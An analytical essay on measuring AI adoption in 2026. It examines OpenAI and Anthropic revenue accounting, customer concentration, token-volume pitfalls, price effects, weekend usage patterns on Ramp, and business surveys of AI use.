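On October 8 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue for September was almost $50 billion, much lower than the $70 billion reported earlier. A source told Reuters that the gap came mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic. Mills, correcting the earlier story, said that investors had wanted comparable figures and that the $70 billion was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method. Technology shares fell that day, partly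 because of worries about how fast OpenAI was growing, according to Dong.

This resolves the $20 billion disagreement between the leaks. The Information reported revenue of $10 billion for the quarter, which makes a final run rate of $70 billion unlikely. By the growth formula, OpenAI's run rate would have had to grow to about three and a half times its starting level in three months, far more than the roughly 70% growth that Mills had reported. The $50 billion in the table above fits both reports, if growth was about the same under both methods.

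The gap also gives a rough estimate of sales through OpenAI's partners. If OpenAI keeps a fifth of these sales, net counting leaves out the other four-fifths. A $20 billion gap would then mean that partners are selling OpenAI's models at a pace of about $25 billion a year, with $5 billion of that included in OpenAI's own figure. The remaining $45 billion of OpenAI's figure would come from its direct sales and advertising.

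This estimate is shaky. According to Reuters, OpenAI leaves out all sales through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google. If it left out every partner sale, the total would be $20 billion rather than $25 billion. If its average share were a third, the total would be $30 billion. Investors who tried to restate one company's figures using the other's method gave up for lack of information, according to Dong. But any of these totals would mean that well over a quarter of what customers spend on OpenAI's products goes through other companies.

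The same adjustment lowers Anthropic's figure much less. About half of its revenue comes through cloud partners, which keep about 16% of that half, or about 8% of the total. Subtracting this from the $81 billion run rate leaves about $74.5 billion.

Using Ehsan's figure for Anthropic at the end of September, the comparison between the two companies comes out like this:

| How both companies count | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
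|---|---|---|---|
| Each by its own method | $71 billion | $50 billion | 42% |
| Both gross | $71 billion | $70 billion | 1% |
| Both net | $65 billion | $50 billion | 31% |

Customers spend about the same amount on the two companies' models, but Anthropic collects far more money. A headline comparing $71 billion with $50 billion doesn't properly measure the difference in either customer spending or the money each company collects.

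The $70 billion figure is also easy to misread. Customers were already spending that much in September, but in October OpenAI was also expecting to reach or pass $70 billion by the end of the year by its own, lower method of counting, according to Dong. Anyone who took the September figure at face value would have thought OpenAI had already met its target, when its run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November.

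### What counting can and cannot change

Counting revenue gross or net can turn a 42% lead into a tie, but it can't explain much of the growth within one company. Anthropic recognized $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much. If partners took the same share in both years, net counting would lower both figures by the same percentage, and the growth rate would not change.

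In the worst case, Anthropic had no partner sales in 2025 and now makes half its sales through partners. Net counting would then leave the 2025 figure unchanged and lower the current one by 8%, and revenue would still have grown more than 11-fold. Even if Anthropic kept only 20 cents of each dollar of partner sales, as OpenAI does with Microsoft, revenue would have grown more than sevenfold. Gross counting is therefore weak evidence that revenue overstates how deeply AI is used.

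A change of counting method partway through a period can distort growth. OpenAI began 2026 with annualized revenue of $20 billion. Comparing that with September's $70 billion suggests that revenue grew 3.5 times in nine months, but the figure is 2.5 times when both are counted the same way. The NYU finance professor Aswath Damodaran, whom Dong cites, accepts either gross or net counting as long as a company sticks to one. Readers of leaked figures should also compare only those counted the same way, but they often can't because leaks rarely include the method.

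Patience wrote that gross counting inflates Anthropic's headline figures relative to companies that count net. That is a fair description for an investor, but gross counting is arguably the better method for judging how much customers use AI. A customer who pays $100 for Claude through Amazon has decided that the work is worth $100, whether Amazon keeps $16 or $80. By this standard, OpenAI's $50 billion is too low, and the withdrawn figure of $70 billion is closer to what its customers were spending.

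Under net counting, a company's revenue can fall while use of its models grows. Suppose a bank that spends $10 million a year on OpenAI's API decides to buy the same service through Microsoft. If OpenAI keeps a fifth of what the bank pays, its revenue from the bank falls to $2 million. If the bank then tripled its use, to $30 million a year, OpenAI would still record only $6 million. Reports on OpenAI don't show that this has happened on a large scale, but ruling it out would take figures for partner sales, which OpenAI hasn't published. Without them, a flat run rate can't be taken to mean flat use.

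## How many customers are behind the revenue

About 40 million customers paid Anthropic in the year to September 2026, and roughly 250 of them probably supplied half the revenue. Revenue was more concentrated in 2025, when two customers supplied almost a quarter of it, but it still comes from too narrow a group to be a good guide to how much a typical firm uses AI. Customer counts can also mislead in either direction, because one account may belong to a two-person start-up or to a company whose product supplies AI to thousands of other firms.

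### The size of the accounts

Of the 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 30, more than 1,900 spent over $1 million and about 250 spent over $10 million, Rijo reported. Together the 11,900 spent $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Sacra. That is an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers spent $9.2 billion, an average of $230. A year of Claude Pro cost $240, so most of them are presumably people with a personal subscription.

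The $2.2 million average is far from typical, since about 10,000 of the 11,900 customers spent less than $1 million. Anthropic doesn't give revenue for each tier, but the tier counts can be used to estimate it. Customers usually bunch towards the lower end of a spending band, so this estimate assumes that those between $100,000 and $1 million spent $300,000 on average, and those between $1 million and $10 million spent $3 million. The top 250 would then have spent the rest of the $26.1 billion.

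| Spending over twelve months | Customers | Average | Total | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10 million | 250 | $72 million | $18.1 billion | 51% |
| $1 million to $10 million | 1,650 | $3 million (assumed) | $5.0 billion | 14% |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 10,000 | $300,000 (assumed) | $3.0 billion | 9% |
| Under $100,000 | 40 million | $230 | $9.2 billion | 26% |

If both assumed averages were twice as high, the share of the top 250 customers would fall from 51% to 29%, but they would still have spent more than the 40 million small customers combined.

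The five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each, and no single customer exceeded 10%. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that two customers supplied 12% each in 2025. The largest customers' share of revenue also fell during 2026. Sacra puts the share from customers outside the top five at 79% in the third quarter, which leaves 21% for the five. Assuming the same five throughout, they must have supplied about 29% in the first half to average 25% over nine months. Their quarterly spending therefore rose by about half from its first-half average, while everyone else's more than doubled.

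*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) concludes that customer concentration is not a major issue. That seems fair for an investor worried about losing one big client, although Anthropic expects to keep earning much of its revenue from a limited number of customers. The faster growth outside the top five is also evidence against the idea that a few huge buyers explain the boom. This growth is weaker evidence about ordinary firms, because 250 customers can be a safe number for a supplier and still a tiny part of the economy.

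*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. At that rate, a company with $20 billion in annual expenses would spend less than $20 million a year on Claude. The technology analyst Ben Bajarin took this as a sign that adoption is still at an early stage. It could equally mean that the models do little at these companies. The small share of spending isn't enough to tell, because a system that decides which payments look fraudulent may cost very little compared with the payments it blocks.

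OpenAI's counts are rougher and older. In November 2025 it announced more than one million business customers, meaning any organization that paid for ChatGPT at work or for the API, and more than seven million ChatGPT seats at work. That is about seven seats per customer, so most of the million were probably small firms or small teams inside large ones. Anthropic (2025) reported more than 300,000 business customers two months earlier. Axios reported that by April 2026 more businesses on Ramp were paying Anthropic than OpenAI, though that comparison covers only Ramp's own customers.

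Anthropic's older count of large accounts isn't comparable with its current one either. The 2025 count included any customer with more than $100,000 of run-rate revenue, a threshold that a firm paying by use could pass by spending about $7,700 in four weeks. The current count requires $100,000 of actual sales over twelve months. A firm that started in July 2026 and spent $20,000 a month would have qualified by September under the old definition, but not under the new one.

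### How much growth came from existing customers

Spending growth among existing customers is better evidence of depth than growth in the number of customers, which mostly shows that more firms are trying AI. Net revenue retention measures that spending growth by comparing what last year's customers spend now with what they spent then.

Anthropic's figure is about 900%. In June, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) had estimated it at 140%, with an upper limit of 170%, and scored the quality of Anthropic's revenue at 9.2 out of 10 based on that estimate.

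Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year, from $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $16.956 billion in the latest quarter. If the customers from the earlier quarter now spend nine times as much, they account for $12.4 billion of the latest quarter's revenue, and customers who joined during the year account for the other $4.5 billion. Existing customers would then have produced about 71% of the growth. At PitchBook's 140%, they would account for only $1.9 billion of the latest quarter's revenue, and almost all of the growth would have come from firms buying Claude for the first time.

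Existing customers' share of growth is 71% only if Anthropic's definition of retention covers every customer from a year earlier, including individual subscribers and customers who have since left. The figure also assumes that Anthropic compares quarters, but comparing twelve-month totals would only lower it to about two-thirds.

The choice of which customers to count matters much more. If the 900% covers only large business accounts, and these supplied half of revenue a year ago, their extra spending would explain just over a third of the growth. The rest could have come from smaller existing customers or from new ones. Companies can also leave out customers who canceled, in which case retention measures only how much the remaining customers' spending grew.

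However it is defined, retention gives most weight to the biggest spenders, so the typical customer's spending may have grown far less than ninefold. But ninefold growth would explain much of the rise in large accounts from 950 to 11,900. At that rate, a firm that spent $12,000 in the year to September 2025, about what the marketing department and the payments company in the earlier example would each pay, would have spent $108,000 in the next year. It would then have counted as a large account, adding to the total without Anthropic gaining a new customer.

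### What one account can contain

Anthropic hasn't named the two customers that each supplied 12% of its 2025 revenue, or about $550 million. QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026) describes a report in The Information that some investors have guessed they are Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both are coding tools that send programmers' requests to Claude or to a rival's model. If the guess is right, the two accounts represented programmers at a great many firms, and use of Claude was less concentrated than Anthropic's revenue.

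When a coding tool such as Cursor signs up a bank that has never used AI, Anthropic records more spending by an existing customer. Part of the 900% could therefore be first-time use by firms that Anthropic doesn't deal with directly.

Anthropic seems to count customers differently when it sells through cloud companies. About 48% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through its three cloud partners, according to McEachran. At least one of them must have carried 16% or more, yet Anthropic reports no customer above 10%. It must be counting the firms that buy through the cloud companies as customers, which fits its gross counting of those sales. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon can therefore count as a customer, while its use of Claude inside Cursor is counted under Cursor's account.

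One firm may also hold several accounts. A bank's engineers might buy through Amazon while its lawyers have Enterprise seats bought directly from Anthropic. Unless Anthropic links the two accounts, it counts the bank as two customers, and if each account spent $60,000, neither would reach the $100,000 tier although the bank spends $120,000.

Large accounts also vary widely in how many employees they have. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports, using Ramp's data, that the top 1% of American businesses by AI spending per employee spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July 2026. The top 10% spent about $650 per employee that month, and the median firm spent $11.95. At the median firm's rate, a company that bought only from Anthropic would need about 700 employees to spend $100,000 in a year, while at the top 1%'s rate it would need two.

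The $7,400 probably doesn't measure how much employees use AI, because some of the highest-spending firms presumably sell products built on the models. Such a firm's bill grows with its sales even if its own staff never open Claude. Kharazian's finding that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the spending may therefore exaggerate how few people benefit from it, for the same reason that Cursor's account would.

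### Seats that nobody uses

A company-wide license has the opposite problem, since it can cover many people who barely use it. Deloitte's terms with Anthropic aren't public, but at the list price of $20 a month, seats for its 470,000 employees would cost $113 million a year. That would put Deloitte in Anthropic's top tier even if no one used the product.

There is little direct evidence on idle seats. The closest figure in Anthropic's filing is average spending by Enterprise users who don't write code, which Rijo reported as under $75 a month. If that includes the $20 seat, up to $55 is left for usage, and at Opus 5.5 prices $55 buys 10 million tokens of reading and 750,000 of writing. An average near that level would mean the group as a whole is far from idle. Many of its members could still be idle, because the average would also be $55 if one user in five spent $275 on usage and the other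 four spent nothing.

Idle seats inflate head counts such as Deloitte's, but they can't inflate Anthropic's revenue by much, because subscriptions bring in only 21% of it. If half of what it sold by subscription went unused, about 90% of its revenue would still pay for work the models had done.

### Customers who break the rules

Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules supplied 5% to 7% of its nine-month revenue. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, at least as much as the average top-five customer spent. Fried cites outside experts who believe much of this revenue came from distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model.

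Customers pay for distillation, but it is a poor sign that firms have built Claude into their work, because the buyer needs a large batch of answers and can stop once it has them. If Anthropic shut these accounts down, its revenue would fall, perhaps noticeably, but most ordinary users of Claude would see no difference. The other rule-breakers are harder to classify. For example, a firm that resells access without permission could have thousands of ordinary users.

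### What customers have promised to spend

According to Sacra, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue not yet recognized at the end of September, up from $10.8 billion in June. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that this figure combines deferred revenue, generally money that customers have paid in advance, with the unrecognized part of contracts they can't cancel. It equals about ten weeks of sales at September's annual run rate of about $71 billion, and some of it may not be recognized for years.

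Most customers have committed to very little spending, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic has been offering discounted token prices to enterprises that accept multi-year deals with minimum spending. So far the deals haven't kept up with sales, and contracted revenue went from 93% of a quarter's revenue in June to 81% in September.

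Low commitment is weak evidence about how deeply customers depend on Claude. A firm that couldn't work without a supplier would normally want a guarantee, but even a heavily dependent customer could sensibly refuse a multi-year minimum when prices are falling this fast. If it agreed to spend $10 million a year and a new model then did the same work for 40% less, it would have to find more work for the model or pay for tokens it didn't need. Low commitment is a risk mainly for Anthropic, which has $69.8 billion of its own purchase and lease commitments due within a year of September.

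### Leaving a supplier and leaving AI

Customers change models quickly. Azhar notes that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Growth explains some of this, because new customers start with new models. But Anthropic's run rate was $30 billion in early April, and if all that spending had stayed with the models of the time, those models would have supplied about 42% of September's $71 billion run rate. They supplied less than 20%, or about $14 billion, so more than half of April's spending must have moved to newer models or stopped within six months. Some customers had no choice, because Anthropic retires old models, a risk it warns about in its filing.

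Some buyers also seem able to switch to another company's model fairly easily. Sacra describes firms that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models are released. Cursor and Copilot let users choose among models from several suppliers. QbitAI adds that many large customers want more than one model, but that replacing one entirely takes work. A firm with an agent in its payment system would have to rewrite instructions and repeat its tests before it could trust a substitute.

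The most useful case is Spellbook, which sells AI contract review. Its product can't work without a model, so it is about as dependent on AI as a firm can be. According to Sacra, Forbes reported that Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, a competing product. Spellbook switched because its supplier had become a rival, which shows that it didn't depend much on Anthropic even though it still needed AI as much as before.

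Other departures could mean less use of AI, which should show up in combined spending on both companies' models. OpenAI's run rate, counted gross as Anthropic counts its own, rose from about $41 billion at the start of July to $70 billion in September. Anthropic's rose only 9%, from $65 billion to $71 billion. The combined run rate grew by a third, from about $106 billion to $141 billion. In October, Anthropic's run rate jumped 14% while OpenAI's was reportedly flat.

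Spending would follow this pattern if customers were moving between two suppliers while using more AI overall. However, the OpenAI figures come from leaks, and each company could also have had good and bad months for its own reasons. The combined total also misses firms that move to open-weight models. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models was "existential".

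## What token volumes measure

Token volumes measure use more directly than revenue does, since a firm that moves its work to a cheaper model spends less even if it uses AI as much as before. But an agent can use seven times as many tokens without finishing more work, and the companies that publish token totals count different things.

### Four kinds of token

Input tokens are everything a model reads, including its instructions, the user's question and any files or earlier conversation. Output tokens are what it writes. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, using reasoning tokens, which companies usually bill as output even if the user never sees them. Cached tokens are input that the model has recently processed and the company has stored for reuse, for which the company charges less.

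Suppose a lawyer asks Claude whether a contract allows early exit. The model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer. At Opus 5.5's output price of $20 per million tokens, the reasoning costs ten cents and the answer costs 0.6 cents. The lawyer didn't ask for the reasoning, which is nearly all of the output, but it may have made the answer right.

Reasoning models spread quickly. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens that had passed through OpenRouter, a service that forwards developers' requests to hundreds of models. Reasoning models' share of these tokens rose from zero to more than half, according to XAGI Labs' summary, *OpenRouter's State of AI*.

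A million tokens has no single price. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists separate prices for input, cached input and output, with another set for long prompts. OpenAI also sells faster service. According to Sacra, Anthropic adds $0.08 for each hour that an agent is active on Anthropic's servers, so part of an agent's bill does not depend on tokens.

### One bug, fixed twice

A model keeps no memory between calls. When an agent fixes a bug, its software therefore has to send the model the whole history of the job at every step, including the instructions, the files the agent has opened, the test results and its earlier notes.

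Say the job starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 5,000 more, of which the model wrote 1,000. The first call reads 20,000 tokens, the second 25,000 and the third 30,000. With *n* steps, the total input is

20,000 × *n* + 5,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a long job uses far more tokens than several short ones. The table compares an agent that finds the fault in 20 steps with one that follows a wrong lead and needs 60. It uses Opus 5.5's prices and assumes cached input costs a tenth of the normal rate.

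| | 20 steps | 60 steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the last call | 115,000 tokens | 315,000 tokens | 2.7 |
| Total input | 1.35 million tokens | 10.05 million tokens | 7.4 |
| Total output | 20,000 tokens | 60,000 tokens | 3.0 |
| Bill without caching | $5.80 | $41.40 | 7.1 |
| Bill with caching | $1.35 | $6.35 | 4.7 |

Both agents fix one bug. The slower one uses more than seven times the tokens and costs between five and seven times as much. (Real agents often shorten their history when it gets too long, which limits the damage.)

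The OpenRouter study fits this pattern. Input tokens quadrupled over the year while output tokens tripled, and programming drove most of the increase.

A rise in tokens can also come from longer tasks that are worth doing. OpenAI's legal team generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, which OpenAI presents as evidence that agents have spread well beyond engineering. By the formula above, tasks about three and a half times as long could produce most of that increase without any rise in the number of tasks. Tasks did get longer. Requests for work that OpenAI estimates at eight hours or more rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. The Next Web, which reported these figures, notes that they all come from the company selling the product. They make it likely that the lawyers gave agents bigger jobs, but they don't show whether the lawyers got 13 times as much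 done.

Better tools can also lower token counts. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that MAI-Code-1-Flash, its own coding model, used 10% fewer tokens at the median while programmers accepted more of its code. Measured by token volume alone, those programmers' use of AI would appear to have fallen.

### Paying attention to who uses most

Amazon and Meta dropped their employee token rankings in May. The American Bazaar, citing Business Insider, describes a similar culture of token spending at OpenAI. Sam Altman said at a company event in June that OpenAI's heaviest internal user uses about 100 billion tokens a month, and called it an embarrassment that someone outside the company used even more. He also acknowledged that customers' worries about cost had become a "huge issue", according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026).

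An OpenAI employee who uses a hundred billion tokens a month averages nearly 39,000 a second, day and night, so they must be running many agents at once. At Opus 5.5's input prices, this would cost somewhere between $40,000 and $400,000 a month, depending on how much of the text was cached. OpenAI doesn't bill its own staff, so this usage doesn't add to its revenue.

A ranking like this is easy to game. An employee who sees an agent following a wrong lead could stop it after 20 steps and write a better instruction, but letting it run to 60 steps earns seven times the score. Having five agents work on the same bug and keeping one answer also raises the score. Token totals from the spring of 2026 include some of this extra usage, and nobody outside the firms can say how much. When a firm drops its leaderboard, its volume can fall even if it gets just as much work done, so a decline in the summer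 isn't good evidence that the firm needed AI less.

Spending limits distort the count in the other direction, by holding down use. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that, from December 1, Microsoft's Copilot licenses for small businesses come with an adjustable default limit of 4,000 credits per user per month for paid use beyond the license. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told analysts in October that the company didn't want customers to feel they were "token-maxxing". Customers who regret a large bill may cancel, so Nadella has a reason to want this, but his position is still a change from the spring, when some companies encouraged heavy use for its own sake.

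### What the published totals count

Google publishes two totals, and the larger is about four times the smaller.

The smaller figure covers customers who call Google's models through its API. CRN Asia's *Google's CEO Pichai on six key product areas for business users* reported it at 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025. Rijo's table shows it rising to more than 10 billion, 16 billion, 22 billion and nearly 32 billion in the four quarters since.

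Google's larger total covers what it calls all its surfaces, meaning its API and its own products, including Search. Google put this total at 1.3 quadrillion (1,300 trillion) tokens a month in October 2025. By May 2026 it was 3.2 quadrillion, according to AllMind's *Google's latest AI numbers are huge*. Someone who searches for a train time and gets an AI summary above the links adds to this total without asking for AI.

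OpenAI's public token figure covers only its API, which processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and about 15 billion by the spring of 2026. It leaves out ChatGPT, which had more than a billion weekly users by August.

Microsoft publishes no comparable total, but it counts the customers above a threshold on Foundry, its platform for building software with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In April, Microsoft said that more than 300 customers were on track to process over a trillion tokens each during the year. By July, four times as many customers were at that pace as a year earlier. The count gives only a minimum for Foundry's total volume, since the platform has more than 100,000 customers and the biggest may process far more than a trillion tokens.

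OpenRouter gives developers one API for reaching any model and automatically switches to another if a supplier fails (Marks, 2026). Asplund (2026), in *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy*, put its traffic at more than 3 trillion tokens a day in June. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) ranks models by the tokens that pass through this service alone, and journalists often use the list to judge which models are winning.

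Converting everything to tokens per minute makes the figures look comparable:

| Total | Date | What it covers | Billion tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2026 | API, Search and other Google products | about 74 |
| Google API | October 2026 | Customers' direct calls to Google's models | nearly 32 |
| OpenAI API | Spring 2026 | Developers' calls, without ChatGPT | about 15 |
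| OpenRouter | June 2026 | Requests it forwards to other companies' models | about 2 |
| Microsoft Foundry | April 2026 | Only customers above a trillion tokens a year | at least 0.6 |

Adding up the last column would not give a reliable total. Google's first row already includes its API tokens. A request that goes through OpenRouter to a Google model should appear in both companies' totals, and a bank's tokens from using an OpenAI model on Foundry might or might not appear in OpenAI's. The figures are also months apart, and Google's API volume doubled in the six months to October. Companies split text into tokens differently, so the same document can be a different number of tokens at each.

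Cached input may matter most. In the 60-step repair, 97% of the input was text the model had already read. A company would report 315,000 tokens for that job if it counted only new input, and 10 million if it counted everything. Companies publish their headline totals without explaining which method they used.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* shows how easy it is to compare token volumes incorrectly. It set OpenAI's 6 billion tokens a minute beside Google's 1.3 quadrillion a month. Google's figure is about 30 billion a minute, five times OpenAI's, but it includes Search. The two companies' API volumes were nearly level, at 6 billion tokens a minute for OpenAI and 7 billion for Google. Neither API figure measures consumer use, the subject of the headline.

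Altman made a similar mistake in June when he put the world average at about 100,000 tokens per person per month. For 8.2 billion people, that is 820 trillion tokens a month, and Google alone had just reported almost four times as much. Altman's figure is much closer to OpenAI's own traffic, since its API processes 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 650 trillion a month.

### Tokens that bring the developers no revenue

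Google's two totals give the best available estimate of how much AI use is not priced per token. In October 2025, its API accounted for about 23% of all its tokens. In May 2026, the share was between 22% and 30%, depending on how much the API had grown since the previous quarter's report. So roughly three-quarters of the tokens Google's models process come from its own products.

Some of that earns money indirectly, through subscriptions or the ads beside search results, so three-quarters is an upper limit for free use at Google. The estimate can't be made more precise because the results Google published in October don't include the number of paying AI subscribers or the Gemini app's revenue. The share may be quite different at other companies, such as Anthropic, that can't add AI to billions of searches as Google can.

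Free use also changes when a company changes its terms. Rijo noted that from October 9, free Gemini accounts lost access to the Flash and Pro models and could use only Flash-Lite. A student who kept asking the same questions might add as many tokens to Google's total as before but get worse answers. The student might instead stop using Gemini or start paying.

Open-weight models, which firms run on their own servers or through a hosting company, are the other large source. Estimates of their share depend heavily on which users they cover. Asplund (2026) reported in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models grew from a small fraction to more than half of OpenRouter's usage between March and July 2026. By contrast, 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used open-source or Chinese models.

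OpenRouter's users are developers who can switch models with each request, so price matters more to them than to a firm with an enterprise contract. Half of OpenRouter's traffic in June was about a billion tokens a minute, less than a twentieth of what Google's API handled. Ramp's figure is a share of firms, so a firm that runs nearly everything on Kimi K3 counts the same as one that tried it briefly.

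Open models are also gaining at larger companies. Microsoft's revenue from open-source models on Foundry increased tenfold, according to *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, AlphaSense's summary of the company's October investor call, but the summary doesn't give the starting amount. Open-weight models probably account for a small part of what American businesses use and a large part of what price-sensitive developers use. Estimating their worldwide share would require data on private servers, which nobody collects.

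Many of these tokens have little to do with work. According to XAGI Labs' summary of the OpenRouter study, roleplay, in which people chat or write stories with invented characters, accounted for 52% of use, apparently counting only open models. That was in 2025, before many coding agents moved to open models, but it is a reason not to treat unpaid tokens as hidden business activity.

### Price and quantity

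Spending on tokens is the average price multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose a firm buys 100 million tokens in September at an average of $5 per million, for a total of $500. In October the average price falls by 21%, to $3.95, and the firm buys 127 million tokens for $502. The supplier's sales to the firm barely change, although the firm uses 27% more tokens.

If the price falls by a fraction *c*, use has to grow by 1/(1 − *c*) − 1 to keep revenue unchanged. That is 11% for a 10% cut, 27% for the 21% cut, and 150% for a 60% cut.

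Kharazian found that the 21% change was in the average price Ramp's customers paid in October. Several developers had been making AI cheaper by then. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had lowered the cost of a task, and Sacra describes OpenAI's API price cuts as aggressive. Google priced Gemini 4 Argon, released on October 13, at $2 per million tokens, half of Opus 5.5's input price (if Google's figure is also for input). Microsoft was promoting a system that combines models, which it said matched the best ones at up to 77% lower cost.

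Ramp customers' spending on AI barely grew in October, though they probably bought over a quarter more tokens than in September. The heaviest spenders had cut back in August. Engineering teams were using AI more but spending less on it than at their summer high.

The typical firm still seems to be increasing its spending, though. Ramp's median firm spent $11.95 per employee in July and $16.32 in October, a rise of 37%. The median among the top 1% rose 38%, from $7,400 to $10,200. Unless Ramp changed its method in between, the weak total must come from a few very large accounts that cut back while most firms spent more. That would fit how concentrated spending is.

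Use may be growing more slowly than rising token counts and falling prices suggest. In the bug repair example, with caching, the 20-step job costs $0.99 per million tokens and the 60-step job costs $0.63, because so much of the longer job is cheap rereading. An agent that takes unnecessary steps raises the token count and lowers the average price, even if the price list stays the same. If more of Ramp's customers let agents run longer in October, that would explain some of the 21% fall in price and some of the extra tokens, without meaning that more work was finished.

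The average price probably fell mainly because the most capable models became cheaper to use, through new releases, discounts or caching. A shift to cheaper models is a less likely main reason, because the most capable models' share of spending rose from 67.7% in September to 69.5% in October. At Microsoft the average price rose, and Foundry's revenue more than tripled in a year partly because it earned more per token. An average price depends on which models customers choose and how long their jobs are, so two sellers can accurately report opposite trends in the same quarter.

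Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which is small by comparison. The loss is 3.4% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been, and Anthropic would have had to sell about 3.5% more to make up for it. The quarter ended before October's fall, and a fifth of the company's revenue comes from subscriptions, which token prices don't affect. The true loss may be even smaller, because some customers surely used Claude more once it was cheaper, and the estimate may not allow for that.

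OpenRouter should be the extreme case of tokens growing faster than revenue. Asplund reports that its tokens nearly tripled between March and July while its revenue per token fell by about 60%. Together, those changes would raise revenue by only about a fifth. But Asplund also estimates that revenue grew 29% a month over those four months, nearly tripling. The three figures can't all describe the same traffic over the same months. It is believable that revenue per token fell, but not that it fell by as much as 60%.

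### Why business tokens drop on Sundays

In Ramp's November 30 note, Kharazian and Stevens reported that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. They concluded from this that employees start and supervise most AI use.

Token use stayed level from Monday to Friday and dropped sharply at the weekend, as spending on company cards did. Sunday accounts for 6.5% of card transactions. If agents worked the same amount every day, Sunday would account for a seventh of tokens, or 14.3%. Kharazian and Stevens found no sign in their data of the "software factories" that many people in technology describe. The note doesn't include the number of firms or the method used to calculate the shares.

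The drop is strong evidence that most business tokens don't come from agents that run nonstop, but it gives strange results as a measure of how much work agents do on their own. If independent agents work evenly through the week and all other use follows the card pattern, a Sunday share of 9.8% implies that independent agents were using about 42% of tokens in late 2025, and a share of 6.3% implies that they were using none by the following summer.

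A collapse in autonomy can't explain the drop in the Sunday share. Microsoft says that automated tasks in Copilot nearly doubled between July and October, that agents opened more than a third of the proposed code changes on GitHub, and that the number they opened rose sixfold in six months.

The mix of customers may have changed. If start-up engineers who work on Sundays accounted for much of the use in 2025, the weekend share would fall as firms with ordinary hours joined. The growth of customer support on Ramp would lower it further, because even a fully automatic support agent is busiest during the hours when customers are most active.

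Sunday's share of tokens can also fall while Sunday use grows. If token use on Ramp grew as fast as it did on Google's API over the same three quarters, it more than tripled overall and doubled on Sundays.

Agents also depend on people for their work. An agent that checks code changes runs without supervision, but only when programmers are submitting them. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, lets users set up a daily automation with one click, which can prepare a morning brief. Someone who wants the brief for work has no reason to schedule it for Sunday.

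The same article says that more than 60% of Codex users run several tasks at once at some point in the day. An employee running five tasks at once can hardly watch each one, so the safer reading of Ramp's data is that employees started the work, not that they supervised it. The difference matters because someone is less likely to catch a mistake before it takes effect if nobody is watching the task.

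Sunday is also an odd day to look for long unattended jobs, because an agent started at 5 p.m. on Friday would have to run for 31 hours to use any tokens on Sunday. Weeknights would be a better place to look, because a three-hour job started at the end of the working day would show up there. If token use fell as sharply after 6 p.m. on a Tuesday as card spending does, Kharazian and Stevens would have a much stronger case.

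## What surveys of firms and workers find

In the autumn of 2026, the US Census Bureau found that about 25% of American businesses used AI, while Ramp found that about 56% paid for it. A few months earlier, nearly nine in ten respondents to a worldwide McKinsey survey said their organizations used AI regularly. All three figures can be right, because each comes from a different group of firms and a different question. AI use can therefore look marginal or universal depending on which figure is quoted.

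Surveys mostly find that AI use is common and spreading steadily but still light, which seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's revenue growing twelvefold in a year.

### The main measures

The official American measure is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the bureau writes to about 200,000 businesses and asks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported the latest rate as 25.0%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted a rate of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, averaged over the six surveys to early October. Rates vary even more by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported a rate of around 14% among retailers in May, while Lichtenberg reported rates above 60% among computing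 and publishing firms.

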